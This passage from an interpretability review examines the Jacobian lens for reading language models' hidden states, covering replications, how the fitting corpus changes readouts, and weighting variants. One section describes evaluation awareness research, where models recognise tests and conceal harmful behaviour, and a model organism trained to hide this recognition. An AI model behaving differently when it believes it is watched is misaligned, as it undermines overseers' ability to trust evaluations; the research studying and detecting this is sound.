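GPT-2 appears to be such a case. The failed replication mentioned in the background section began with the smallest version of the model, which has 124 million parameters. The replication's author rewrote the lens code and checked it. With J replaced by the identity matrix, the output matched the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives agreed with the measured effects of small nudges to within one part in a million. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the results that followed.

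The first metric was the rank that each lens gives to the model's own top next token, on 60 prompts that the author had kept out of the fit. The logit lens had median ranks between 1 and 43 across all layers. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers, with median ranks in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. The second metric, at layer 9, was the probability that each lens gives to the tokens one to five positions ahead. The J-lens's log-probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's at every distance, which corresponds to probabilities roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower.

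Refitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 should more than halve the sampling error, but the J-lens still performed worse at every layer. Its median ranks in the first three layers were 11,184, 12,717 and 9,493, and the deficit on later tokens remained between 8.6 and 9.1 nats.

Changing which positions entered the average made a much larger difference. With no positions left out, the J-lens's median ranks in early layers averaged 8,320. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence, as Anthropic's code does, reduced this to 1,937, and leaving out 32 reduced it to 408. The logit lens still did better at every layer. Choosing different positions changes J itself, while adding sequences only reduces the error in estimating it.

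Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J seemed to help the J-lens, which then won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and the lists consisted of filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well by listing them regardless of the prompt. Correcting both lenses for word frequency changed their ranks considerably but not the outcome.

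On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the logit lens outperformed the J-lens at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other, with ranks of 220 and 221. The author concludes that the gap between the two lenses widens with scale. The figures for later tokens suggest the opposite, since the J-lens trailed by 5.0 to 7.3 nats on the medium model, compared with 8 to 9 on the small one. However, the gap between the first distance and the later ones was larger on the medium model.

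Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's weak next-token prediction as "a feature rather than a defect", which partly answers the replication. The replication's first metric measures next-token prediction, so a loss on that metric does not count against the lens's stated purpose. On Claude, the J-lens beat its rivals at finding unspoken intermediate concepts and directions that change the model's answers, but neither of the replication's metrics tests these abilities.

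The reply is less convincing for the second metric. The averaged Jacobian includes effects on later positions, so it should help with tokens several positions ahead. Measuring probabilities may exaggerate the failure, though. A lens that puts nearly all its probability on a few irrelevant tokens loses a similar number of nats at every distance, which is consistent with the small model's nearly constant loss. Favoring irrelevant tokens would still be a defect, because they would fill the top of the list that people read.

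The research engineer's analysis of GPT-2 medium suggests a similar defect. The J-lens also matched that model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens did. The engineer attributes this to J amplifying a few directions about ten times as strongly as the residual stream's direct path does, which gives too much weight to punctuation and grammatical words. Replacing J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix, improved agreement at all layers. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the lens approaches the logit lens as λ grows. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens, which suggests that J adds useful information once its strongest directions no longer dominate. The margin is small, and some of the engineer's comparisons use only 32 samples.

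The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, where Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and leave open whether smaller ones have a comparable J-space. In a commentary on their work, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of their findings on an open-weight model, so the method's successes are not confined to Claude. GPT-2 still lacks a test of recovery and causal effect that uses a few hundred prompts per fit and several refits.

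## What changes with the language and type of text

Refitting a lens on similar texts gives a baseline for judging the effect of changing the corpus. Matteo He and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used such a baseline in *Sparse Readout Prism*, where they fitted lenses on web text in different languages and applied each lens to the same hidden states. They found that the predicted tokens depend on the corpus used to fit the lens, which they call corpus conditionality.

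### English, Chinese and German fits

For two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, He and colleagues built each lens by averaging the Jacobian over texts in one language from C4, a large collection of web pages. They then applied the English and Chinese lenses to the same 80 prompts, at the last token and at four layers per model. The hidden states were the same for every lens.

On Ministral, they drew two separate sets of 100 texts for each language, which gave two English and two Chinese lenses. This let them compare lenses within each language as well as between English and Chinese. The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first. The columns show layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 on Ministral and layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 on Qwen.

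| Lenses compared | Texts per lens | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese, first pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese, second pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, English and English | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
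| Qwen, English and Chinese | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen, English and German | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen, English and German | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |

At layer 22 of Ministral, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on every prompt, while two lenses in the same language disagreed on at most a tenth. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. The two English–Chinese pairs share no texts, yet their results are nearly the same at every layer.

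Qwen had only one fit per language, so the evidence against sampling error is less direct. Tripling the number of texts should cut the squared sampling error to a third, which should also have reduced any disagreement due to chance. But averaged over the four layers, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 64.8% of prompts with 100 texts and 64.5% with 300.

The German comparison, which used 90 prompts, rules out the Chinese writing system as the whole explanation. English and German share an alphabet, and He and colleagues excluded cognates, yet the English and German lenses still disagreed on 80–87% of prompts at the earliest layer. By layer 29 this fell to under 30%, whereas the English and Chinese lenses still disagreed on more than 60%. Lenses generally converge towards the output because fewer layers remain for the Jacobian to summarise, and the experiment doesn't explain why the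 gap for Chinese persists.

Some of the disagreement may be trivial. On Ministral, He and colleagues compared token IDs, and a vocabulary often has separate tokens for "London" with and without a preceding space. Chinese text rarely uses spaces, so a Chinese fit might rank the version without a space higher. This would count as a different top token even though the word is the same.

The corpora probably differ in topic and format as well as language, since Chinese web pages are not translations of English ones. Fitting lenses on the same documents in two languages would isolate the effect of language. Separating language from content matters less when deciding whether to trust a lens, because any real corpus has both a language and a subject matter.

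The choice of corpus also affects methods that don't use derivatives. He et al. fitted ridge translators, which are linear maps trained by penalised regression and related to the tuned lens, on the English and Chinese texts. On Qwen, the top tokens from the English and Chinese translators differed on 91%, 94%, 78% and 24% of prompts at the four layers. When both methods were fitted on the same English texts, the Jacobian lens and the ridge translator disagreed on 92% of prompts at the earliest layer and 49% at the latest. Changing the method can therefore alter the top token about as often as changing the language.

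### Why a lens would answer in the language of its corpus

One prompt is a statement in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing, followed by a question about the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens predicts "London" and the Chinese lens predicts the Chinese equivalent, 伦敦. A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose the hidden state contains a number m for how strongly it represents the city, and a number z for the language of the text, with 0 for English and 1 for Chinese. Let the later layers compute

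score of "London" = m(1 − z)

score of 伦敦 = mz

On the Chinese prompt, where m = 1 and z = 1, the model gives 伦敦 a score of 1 and "London" a score of 0. The slope with respect to m is 1 − z for "London" and z for 伦敦. The slope with respect to z is −m for "London" and m for 伦敦.

In an English corpus, z is always 0. Few texts mention London, so suppose m averages 0.01. The averaged slopes for "London" are then 1 with respect to m and −0.01 with respect to z, and those for 伦敦 are 0 and 0.01. Multiplying these slopes by the state on the Chinese prompt gives 0.99 for "London" and 0.01 for 伦敦. The same calculation with a Chinese corpus gives −0.01 for "London" and 1.01 for 伦敦.

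Each lens therefore gives the city's name in the language of its own corpus. The state does encode that the prompt is in Chinese, but this barely affects the lens's output, because changing the language affects the word for London only where London is under discussion, which is rare in the corpus. Averaging can remove only what varies across the corpus, so it leaves in the influence of the language when the whole corpus is in one language, even though it is meant to remove whatever is specific to a context.

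Real lenses are less extreme. He and colleagues measured how often the apparent language changes by recording the most frequent script among each lens's top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script was Latin for the English lens and Chinese for the Chinese lens. Control prompts, whose answers are digits or proper nouns written identically in both languages, showed no such split, as expected if the lenses differ in how they name a concept.

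With 300 texts per lens, it was less common for one lens to give Latin script and the other Chinese script, but the lenses disagreed no less often overall. The evidence for this split is therefore weaker than the evidence that the lenses disagree. About half of the prompts show no split, and on many of these the lenses must differ in some other way.

### What this means for "thinking in English"

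Researchers have often used the language of the top tokens as evidence about the language a model works in. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the J-lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, as well as the word "Chinese". The team suggests that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately tracks the language it must reply in.

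The word lists alone cannot show that Claude thinks in English. Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on text resembling pretraining data. If that text is mostly English, as large web collections usually are, then even a concept stored in no particular language would appear as "big". A lens fitted on Chinese text might have shown 大 for the same hidden state, and by the same reasoning, we would have concluded that Claude thinks in Chinese.

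Gurnee and colleagues also have evidence that does not rely on reading the list. When they swapped the J-lens vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This is good evidence that the Chinese answer depends on a direction that the lens labels with an English word, but it does not show whether the direction itself is English.

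In the London model, the English lens's vector for "London" is (1, −0.01), where the entries are the slopes for m and z. The Chinese lens's vector for 伦敦 is (1, 0.01). The two vectors point in nearly the same direction, so swapping either one with the vector for another city would change the answer equally well. The experiment on Claude would come out the same way if "big" were the English lens's name for a concept that both languages share. Gurnee and colleagues describe the result in nearly these terms, as consistent with earlier findings of a shared representation aligned with English.

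Repeating the swap with vectors from a Chinese lens would help decide between the two descriptions. If exchanging the vectors for 大 and 长 from that lens worked as well as exchanging "big" and "long", the English labels would be due to the corpus. If it failed while the English vectors still worked, there would be good reason to think the intermediate step is closer to English. He and colleagues did not intervene on their models, so their experiment weakens the inference from word lists but does not establish what language, if any, the models use internally.

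The same difficulty affects claims that a model thinks in several languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applies the J-lens to a model that processes sound, using 948 clips with English prompts. The top readout was a real word at 863,770 combinations of layer and position. Of these words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese, and no other language exceeded 4.3%. On one music clip, the readout lists contained the word for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

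The study includes a sensible check that the Chinese words are not just frequent tokens that the lens promotes everywhere. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30% of the music clips but only 6% of the 610 others, and Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common on birdsong as elsewhere. This shows that the words track what is in the recording. It doesn't show that the 38.5% is a property of the model, because corpus conditionality also produces words that fit the content, as 伦敦 (London) does in the London example. Refitting the lens on English-only or Chinese-only text could change the shares without changing the match between music clips and music words.

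The logit lens avoids this problem because it uses no corpus, but the languages of its tokens are still hard to interpret. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) uses the lens to compare models that reason in Japanese, and finds that Qwen-3 shifts towards English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese. The study treats these readings as suggestive rather than causal. It also groups Japanese and Chinese together as "non-English", because they share so many characters that it is often impossible to tell which language a single token belongs to. Counting scripts, as He and colleagues did, has a similar limit, because Latin script could be English, German or Italian.

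A word list in several languages offers some protection when the aim is to detect a concept in any language. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, for example, uses a list of 15 English words for falsity and confusion and 35 Chinese ones taken from the model's own reasoning. A lens that switches from "wrong" to its Chinese equivalent would still add to the count. But because the list has more Chinese words than English ones, a corpus that pushed the readouts towards Chinese might raise the count even if the hidden states stayed the same.

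### Different words from shared features

If "London" and 伦敦 express the same underlying content, comparing two lenses by their top tokens exaggerates how much they differ. He et al. therefore looked for a unit of comparison smaller than a token. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, breaks each row of the unembedding matrix into reusable parts.

They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows, so that the row for token v becomes

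w_v = μ + Σ_i z_v,i d_i + r_v

Here μ is the average row, each d_i is the direction of one feature, z_v,i measures how much of that feature token v contains, and r_v is a remainder. Most z_v,i are zero. A lens gives token v the score w_v · s, where s is the state that the lens passes to the unembedding matrix. Feature i therefore contributes z_v,i (d_i · s) to the score. The features come from the model's unembedding matrix and stay the same for every lens, so contributions from different fits can be compared.

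For example, suppose the row for "London" contains 2 units of a "British capital" feature and 1 unit of a "Latin script" feature, and the row for 伦敦 contains 2 units of the capital feature and 1 unit of a "Chinese script" feature (the numbers are invented). The English lens produces a state whose alignments with the capital, Latin script and Chinese script features are 3, 2 and 0. "London" therefore scores (2 × 3) + (1 × 2) = 8, and 伦敦 scores 6. The Chinese lens produces a state with alignments 3, 0 and 2, which reverses the scores. The top words differ, but the capital feature contributes 6 of the top word's 8 points in both cases.

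He and colleagues call the feature with the largest absolute contribution to a lens's top score the dominant feature. In the actual London example, both lenses have the same dominant feature. Across all combinations of prompt and layer in which the English and Chinese lenses predicted different top tokens, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and in 60–61% on Ministral.

Much of the disagreement is therefore a matter of naming. But on Qwen, more than half of the cases do not share a dominant feature, so the lenses' outputs may differ in content too. This happens most at layer 21, the earliest layer tested, where the dominant features matched on only 26% of all prompts, compared with 70–75% at the three later layers. Tripling the number of texts changed these figures by at most two percentage points. People who use the J-lens to find intermediate steps often look at middle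 layers, where the choice of corpus seems to matter most.

A single feature is also a small part of a score. Across six models that He and colleagues analysed, a typical score needed between 65 and 107 features to account for 80% of the total absolute contribution. They therefore compared the complete lists of contributions as well, using the cosine between them:

| Contributions compared | Mean cosine |
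|---|---|
| Two Ministral lenses fitted on the same language | 0.98–0.99 |
| English and Chinese lenses, all prompts, either model | about 0.70 |
| English and Chinese lenses on Qwen, only where top tokens differ | 0.54 |
| Different concepts from the same kind of task | below 0.10 |

In the third row, removing the dominant features reduces the cosine from 0.54 to 0.44, so the overlap extends beyond one large shared feature. The English and Chinese readings are far more similar than readings of two different concepts, but clearly less similar than two refits in the same language. Changing the corpus alters both how much weight the shared features receive and which word comes first.

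The features also depend partly on a corpus. He and colleagues trained the autoencoder partly on rows chosen by how often their tokens rank highly when the model reads English Wikipedia, and they added a penalty for errors in the top token's score on English text. The dictionary may therefore describe English words more accurately than Chinese ones. On Ministral, a dictionary half as wide gave similar overlap between the languages, which suggests that the overlap does not depend much on dictionary size but does not test the effect of the training text. A version trained on Chinese passages would show whether the 44% and the 60–61% depend on the use of English text.

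### A null result on task scores

Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the distribution of texts and excluding some token positions. They report that neither meaningfully improved on their default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They give two examples, both of excluded positions: the first few tokens of a text, and positions where the next token is not a letter or a number. At first sight, their finding seems to conflict with lenses that disagree on up to 100% of prompts.

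The two groups measured different things, however. He and colleagues compared two lenses with each other at a fixed layer. Gurnee and colleagues used their recovery score, which gives credit for a known concept at any layer. Suppose two lenses read the spider prompt at three layers, with these top words:

| Layer | Lens A | Lens B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | web | animal |
| Middle | spider | legs |
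| Late | legs | spider |

The two lenses give different results at every layer, but both rank "spider" first at some layer, so both get a perfect score for recovery. By this measure they are equally good at finding the concept, even though they differ on the layer at which the model identifies the animal.

The logarithmic scale for k also makes the recovery score less sensitive to rank. If the curve runs to k = 100, a concept whose best rank is second instead of first loses log 2/log 100, or about 15%, of the score for that prompt. In a comparison of top tokens, the same drop counts as complete disagreement.

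The null result, "no meaningful improvement", is compatible with a restricted corpus producing different lists of equal quality or making the lens worse. Restricting a broad mixture of text is also presumably a milder change than replacing English with Chinese. Sonnet 4.5 may be less sensitive to the reference text than a model with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but these two experiments are not enough to tell.

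I therefore don't think these findings contradict each other. Gurnee et al. provide some evidence that a broad default corpus is good enough for finding concepts. He et al. show that the top word, its language and its layer still depend partly on the corpus. A direct test would score the English and Chinese lenses on recovery, accepting the concept's name in either language. Equal scores would mean that the lenses find the same concepts under different names, while unequal scores would mean that the choice of corpus affects which concepts a lens can find.

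### Code, mathematics and conversation

There is much less evidence about the effect of text type than about the effect of language. Bakouch includes corpus dependence among his six experiments on open models, and he warns generally that the averaged Jacobian is specific to a distribution of text, so changing the text changes the measurement. The same follows from the theory, but only refitting a lens on code or chat logs can show how much it changes.

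Such refits would need a different comparison from the top-token comparison that worked for English and Chinese. Comparing top tokens reveals a change of language because two languages usually have different words for the same thing, but it can miss a change of subject area because the same word often means different things in different subjects. A lens fitted on software documentation and one fitted on nature writing might both rank "bug" first for the same hidden state, one because of features related to crashes and the other because of features related to insects. A researcher who compared only the top tokens would conclude that the corpus made no difference.

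Sparse Readout Prism could detect a difference of this kind. He et al. applied it to Qwen3.5-2B on the unfinished sentence "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens scored "bug" about 20 points above "insect", and the features that contributed most to this margin were about software defects. When the prompt was about a crawling creature, insect features contributed more to the score of "bug".

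To test this beyond chosen examples, they used a public collection of 20 ambiguous words in labelled contexts. For each sense of a word, they selected the eight features that best distinguished it in training contexts, then assigned each new context to the sense whose features contributed most. Accuracy, with every sense weighted equally, was 90% on Qwen3.5-2B and 92% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 41% when the training labels were shuffled. These tests used the same lens across different contexts. A simple extension would be to compare a lens fitted on code with one fitted on prose in the same context.

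### Lenses read on text unlike their corpus

Most people who use a J-lens take a ready-made one, typically fitted on Wikipedia, and apply it to whatever they want to study, so they never have to choose between English and Chinese text for fitting. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used a ready-made lens to estimate when a reasoning model's answer is likely to be wrong.

Researchers took the J-lens vectors of words from published lists expressing uncertainty ("ambiguous", "doubtful") and certainty ("doubtless", "conclusive"). They averaged the uncertainty vectors within each of four categories, then subtracted the average vector for the matching certainty words. They used the hidden state's alignment with the resulting directions as a signal of doubt. For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-27B, they used public lenses fitted on WikiText. For Magistral 1.1, they fitted their own lens on 100 WikiText-103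 passages of 128 tokens.

The models' own reasoning on university-level questions, olympiad mathematics and trivia is very different from encyclopedia articles. The signal comes from the special token that marks the end of the reasoning, which does not occur in those articles. The lens is therefore used at a type of position that contributed nothing to its average, often far beyond the 128th token.

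Braun and colleagues report how well the signal separates wrong answers from right ones as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 50%. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and using length alone as the score gives an AUROC of 68.6%. The figures below come from comparing only answers of similar length, which reduces the AUROC for length to about 52%. Entropy here means the average spread of the model's next-token probabilities during the reasoning.

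| Model | Lens signal alone | Entropy alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 66.3% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66.7% | 68.9% | 71.0% |
| Magistral 1.1 | 67.6% | 62.6% | 68.3% |

A lens averaged over Wikipedia retains useful information about mathematical reasoning. Combining its signal with entropy works better than entropy alone on every model, though the separation remains modest. The lens also does not depend on the model's text expressing uncertainty. The combined score was still 68.6% on the 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning texts that contained none of the uncertainty words.

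The signal may be less sensitive to the corpus than a ranked list because it averages over dozens of words, so an oddity in one word's vector has little influence. Subtracting the certainty words also removes any error that affects both sets equally. This could explain the result, but Braun and colleagues did not test it by changing the texts. They compared the J-lens with the R-lens on Qwen3.5-27B and found that the two signals rise and fall together across layers. Both lenses used the same data, so this comparison tests only the effect of how derivatives are computed. It is unknown whether a lens fitted on worked mathematics would raise the 66.7%.

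Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder case because researchers usually cannot verify whether a model recognised the test in a given prompt. The J-lens looked promising here because Gurnee and colleagues saw words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's readouts during safety tests. When they removed the corresponding directions, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

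In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from hidden states that precede it. Their lens came from the model before this training, so it could not have picked up the sign's new meaning. They tried 22 readouts, which added up the probability the lens gives to words about evaluation at each state. Some also subtracted the probability of words about ordinary use.

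The best lens readout, taken just before the model starts to reason, reached a median AUROC of 71.7% over four sets of prompts. Its AUROC on individual sets ranged from 82.1% on real user conversations to 51.6%, practically chance, on prompts that contain hints of a test environment. A readout based on Anthropic's word list had a median of 53.1%. The best linear classifier reached 66.1%, and a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states reached 63.2%, so the lens did comparatively well on a task that was hard for every method.

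Even 71.7% is probably too high, because it comes from the best of 22 readouts and one of the four prompt sets is flawed. The prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with 97.3% accuracy. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet.

The corpus is one possible cause among several. The lens was also read on a model with different weights from the one it was fitted on, and the choice of word list matters, since two lists applied to the same lens give results almost 19 percentage points apart. The corpus and the word list also interact, because a fixed list only works if it contains the words the lens produces when the model recognises a test. With a corpus about novels and films, a nudge towards "this situation is staged" might mainly raise the score for "fictional". With a corpus full of exam papers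 and software tests, the same nudge might raise "test" or "evaluation" instead. A list of evaluation words would detect the recognition only with the second corpus, although the hidden state is the same in both cases.

To address this, He and colleagues propose keeping the language and the task fixed, varying how often the fitting texts discuss oversight, and comparing the feature contributions on identical hidden states. Donnelly and colleagues' section sign could supply the missing ground truth. If lenses fitted on different texts predict it equally well, the corpus is not the obstacle. The experiment would require a moderate amount of computing time. Fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on a single graphics processor, and a model three times as large would take proportionally longer.

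## Filtering, weighting and grouping the contexts

Lenses fitted on English and Chinese differ because their texts differ. A researcher can also keep the texts and change how much each part of them counts. Number all the source–target pairs in a corpus, and write D_i for the Jacobian of pair i and w_i for its weight. Every averaged Jacobian then has the form

J = Σ_i w_i D_i

The ordinary J-lens weights all source-target pairs within a prompt equally, although a small change at the source affects some targets a lot and others hardly at all. Several groups have tried other weights, hoping for clearer word lists.

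### Where the energy lies

Yan and colleagues measure the strength of a pair by its Jacobian energy, the squared size of its matrix:

E_ℓ(t, t′) = ‖∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t‖²

In Qwen3-8B, the total energy is highest for early layers, whose states have the most computation ahead of them, and falls towards the output. Within each layer, a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the energy, and this concentration increases with depth.

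In a plot of the 400 strongest pairs per layer, about 13% of the total, many pairs lie on or near the diagonal, where the target is the source position itself or one close to it. Yan and colleagues call these pairs short horizons because they mainly prepare the next token. The remaining strong pairs form lines across the plot, where one source affects many later positions or many sources affect one target. Yan and colleagues call such a source or target position a sparse concept if it is stable across prompts and falls on an interpretable token.

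Stability across prompts is an odd criterion for identifying a concept, because unrelated passages rarely mention the same thing in the same place. Such stability is more likely to reflect the first token of the text, which transformers often attend to heavily whatever the word is.

Energy also exaggerates how unequal the contributions are, because it squares their sizes, whereas the lens adds up the matrices. In the earlier example of a 128-token prompt, where each effect on a later position is 5% as strong as the same-position effect, same-position pairs supply 24% of the summed sizes but 86% of the energy. If the many weak effects point the same way, they can supply most of the average. The energy figures alone therefore do not establish Yan and colleagues' conclusion that a minority of pairs dominates the J-lens.

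### Keeping only the strongest pairs

A better test is to fit the lens on only the strongest pairs. Yan and colleagues did this with the same 200 examples and two scores they had used to compare target positions. One score measures how widely the intermediate concept appears, and the other measures over how many final layers the next token is already correct.

| Pairs in the average | Concept score, all prompts | Concept score, multi-step questions | Next-token score |
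|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 13.28 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 16.75 | 0.63 |

Keeping only the strongest 10–20% of pairs raises the overall concept score by about 18%. Dropping only the weakest half makes no difference, so the gain comes from removing pairs of middling strength. Adding back those ranked between the top 20% and the top 50% lowers the score from 22.14 back to 18.60.

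Discarded pairs that still lower the score after averaging must push the readout in a common direction. Yan and colleagues describe the discarded pairs as noise, but random noise would mostly cancel over 200 examples with many pairs in each. The common direction may be toward punctuation and grammatical words, since the averaged Jacobian of GPT-2 medium gives them too much weight.

The lens built from the strongest 1% of pairs is probably nearly the same as the same-position lens. In any prompt shorter than 199 tokens, same-position pairs make up more than 1% of all pairs, so they can fill the entire 1%. The two lenses also score within 10% of each other on all six kinds of prompt in the test.

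This suggests that the gain at 10–20% has a simpler explanation, which is that removing most of the later-position pairs gives the same-position pairs more influence on the average. A useful control would be to multiply all later-position Jacobians by one constant below 1, which would have a similar effect without selecting any pairs. If this also reached a score of 22, the energy ranking would be unnecessary.

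The gain also varies by prompt type. With the 20% filter, the score rises from 40.07 to 48.40 on multilingual prompts and from 14.40 to 19.03 on prompts with spelling mistakes. On multi-step questions, which most resemble the spider prompt, no energy filter beats the unfiltered lens, and the version without same-position pairs scores best.

Filtering by pair is expensive, too, because it gives up the shortcut of adding the targets together before the backward pass.

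### Why simpler filters made no difference

The position filters that Gurnee and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meaningfully improve results. One likely reason is that dropping a few opening tokens removes few pairs. The first four positions in a 128-token prompt account for 6% of all pairs, while the successful energy filters discard 80–90%. Mild filtering did not help on Qwen3-8B either, even when it removed half the pairs.

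Their recovery score could also miss a gain like the one on Qwen3-8B, because a filter may make the same concepts visible at 18% more combinations of layer and position without revealing new ones.

The model probably matters too. In the GPT-2 replication, leaving out the first 16 positions improved the J-lens's early readouts far more than adding text did, so the opening tokens are evidently very harmful in that model. An energy filter might not remove them. If their Jacobians are large, the filter would keep them and discard lower-energy but more useful pairs. Energy corresponds to the magnitude factor in the theory of averaging and doesn't measure context coherence, so a high-energy pair can still be misleading.

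### The J++ lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey select positions by the quality of the readouts instead of by strength. Their J++ lens, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in October 2026, starts by clustering the hidden states at each layer, so that similar states fall into one group. Each cluster k then gets its own averaged Jacobian J_k, and a weighted sum merges the clusters into a single matrix:

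J = Σ_k w_k J_k

If prompts have equal length and w_k is the cluster's share of the source positions, this is the ordinary J-lens. The J++ lens learns the weights, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts.

A small cluster can change which token ranks first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 70% of the source positions are ordinary words, 20% are punctuation and 10% are opening tokens. For one hidden state, the three cluster Jacobians give "spider" scores of 3, 1 and 0, and give the comma scores of 1, 2 and 20. With the ordinary weights, "spider" gets 2.3 and the comma gets 3.1, so the comma ranks first. Setting the weight of the opening tokens to zero leaves "spider" at 2.3 and lowers the comma to 1.1.

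Grouping by source position needs hardly any extra computation, because a backward pass already produces a separate derivative for each source position. The program only has to add each one to the running total for its group.

The J++ lens has one matrix per layer, so software written for the J-lens can use it unchanged, and every token still has exactly one vector. However, all hidden states at a layer share this matrix, whichever cluster they belong to. In the snow example, clustering might separate the Norwegian texts from the Australian ones, but their effects of +2 and −1 would still be combined into one number. The weights can move that number closer to one country's effect, but the difference between the two is lost. Reading each state with its own cluster's matrix would preserve the difference, and would give each token several vectors instead of one.

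Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain the improvement by saying that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. If the noise is random, averaging over more text should also reduce its effect. For example, if independent positions all have the same mean Jacobian, with variance 1 for 90% of them and variance 100 for the rest, the average over n positions has variance 10.9/n. Dropping the noisy tenth reduces this to 1.1/n, about the same as using ten times as much text.

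Larger corpora have not helped much so far, on either Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-2. Some positions may therefore have a consistent but unhelpful effect, and adding text would only make the estimate of that effect more precise. Fitting both lenses on increasingly large corpora would show which explanation is right, because an advantage due to noise should shrink as the corpus grows.

According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++ lens reveals intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the J-lens and the R-lens across their evaluations. Their short report gives no scores, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary work. Besides the clustering, the J++ lens uses the R-lens's backward pass and removes spurious tokens from the finished word lists.

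Cleaning the lists can raise a score by itself. If a concept ranks 14th and five of the tokens above it are junk, deleting them moves it to ninth, inside the top ten, even though the matrix hasn't changed. The comparison with the R-lens controls for the backward pass, but it isolates the benefit of clustering only if both lenses' lists were cleaned the same way.

### Changing the derivatives instead of the weights

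The R-lens modifies the backward pass, which changes the matrices D_i but leaves every weight w_i as it is. The change is meant to stop errors from building up as the derivative passes back through many curved functions, a problem that is worst in early layers. For example, on the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never shows the correct spelling at that position.

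Even with a better backward pass, the lens still depends on its texts. In the small model of the word for London, the scores of "London" and 伦敦 are products of two signals, and the R-lens halves both slopes of a product. With an English corpus, the readout on the Chinese prompt falls from 0.99 for "London" and 0.01 for 伦敦 to 0.495 and 0.005, so "London" still scores higher by the same ratio. Real R-lenses apply their rules inside a much more complicated network, but they average over a corpus in the same way, so an English–Chinese comparison would be just as informative for them.

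### Giving different lags different weights

Context is not the only thing an average can weight. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight the lags τ by a wave of frequency ω:

J^ω = E_c (1/H) Σ_τ e^(−iωτ) K(c, τ)

K(c, τ) is again the Jacobian from context c to the position τ tokens later, and H is the longest lag. At ω = 0 every weight is 1, which gives their version of the ordinary lens. At ω = π the weights alternate between −1 and 1. At other frequencies the weights are complex numbers, used to track effects that repeat every 2π/ω tokens.

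Suppose that a nudge to a document's topic has the same effect at four successive lags, while a nudge to the word type has an effect that changes sign with every token:

| Direction | Effects at lags 1 to 4 | Average at ω = 0 | Average at ω = π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Word type | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The alternating weights reverse what the ordinary average keeps and loses.

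Ostrow and colleagues tried the full range of frequencies on the version of their clock-hand task in which the hands move at different speeds. In both the ideal filter and the trained transformer, the lens gave the most weight to the hand whose speed matched ω. The published curves come from one training run of a two-layer model. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that these lenses could separate fast-changing information, such as syntax, from slow-changing information in a language model, but they have not tested this. They also suggest looking for directions with *low* context coherence, to find what the ordinary lens cancels.

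A frequency-tuned lens would be cheap to compute. The lag is t′ − t, so the weight splits into one factor that depends only on the target and another that depends only on the source:

e^(−iω(t′−t)) = e^(−iωt′) × e^(iωt)

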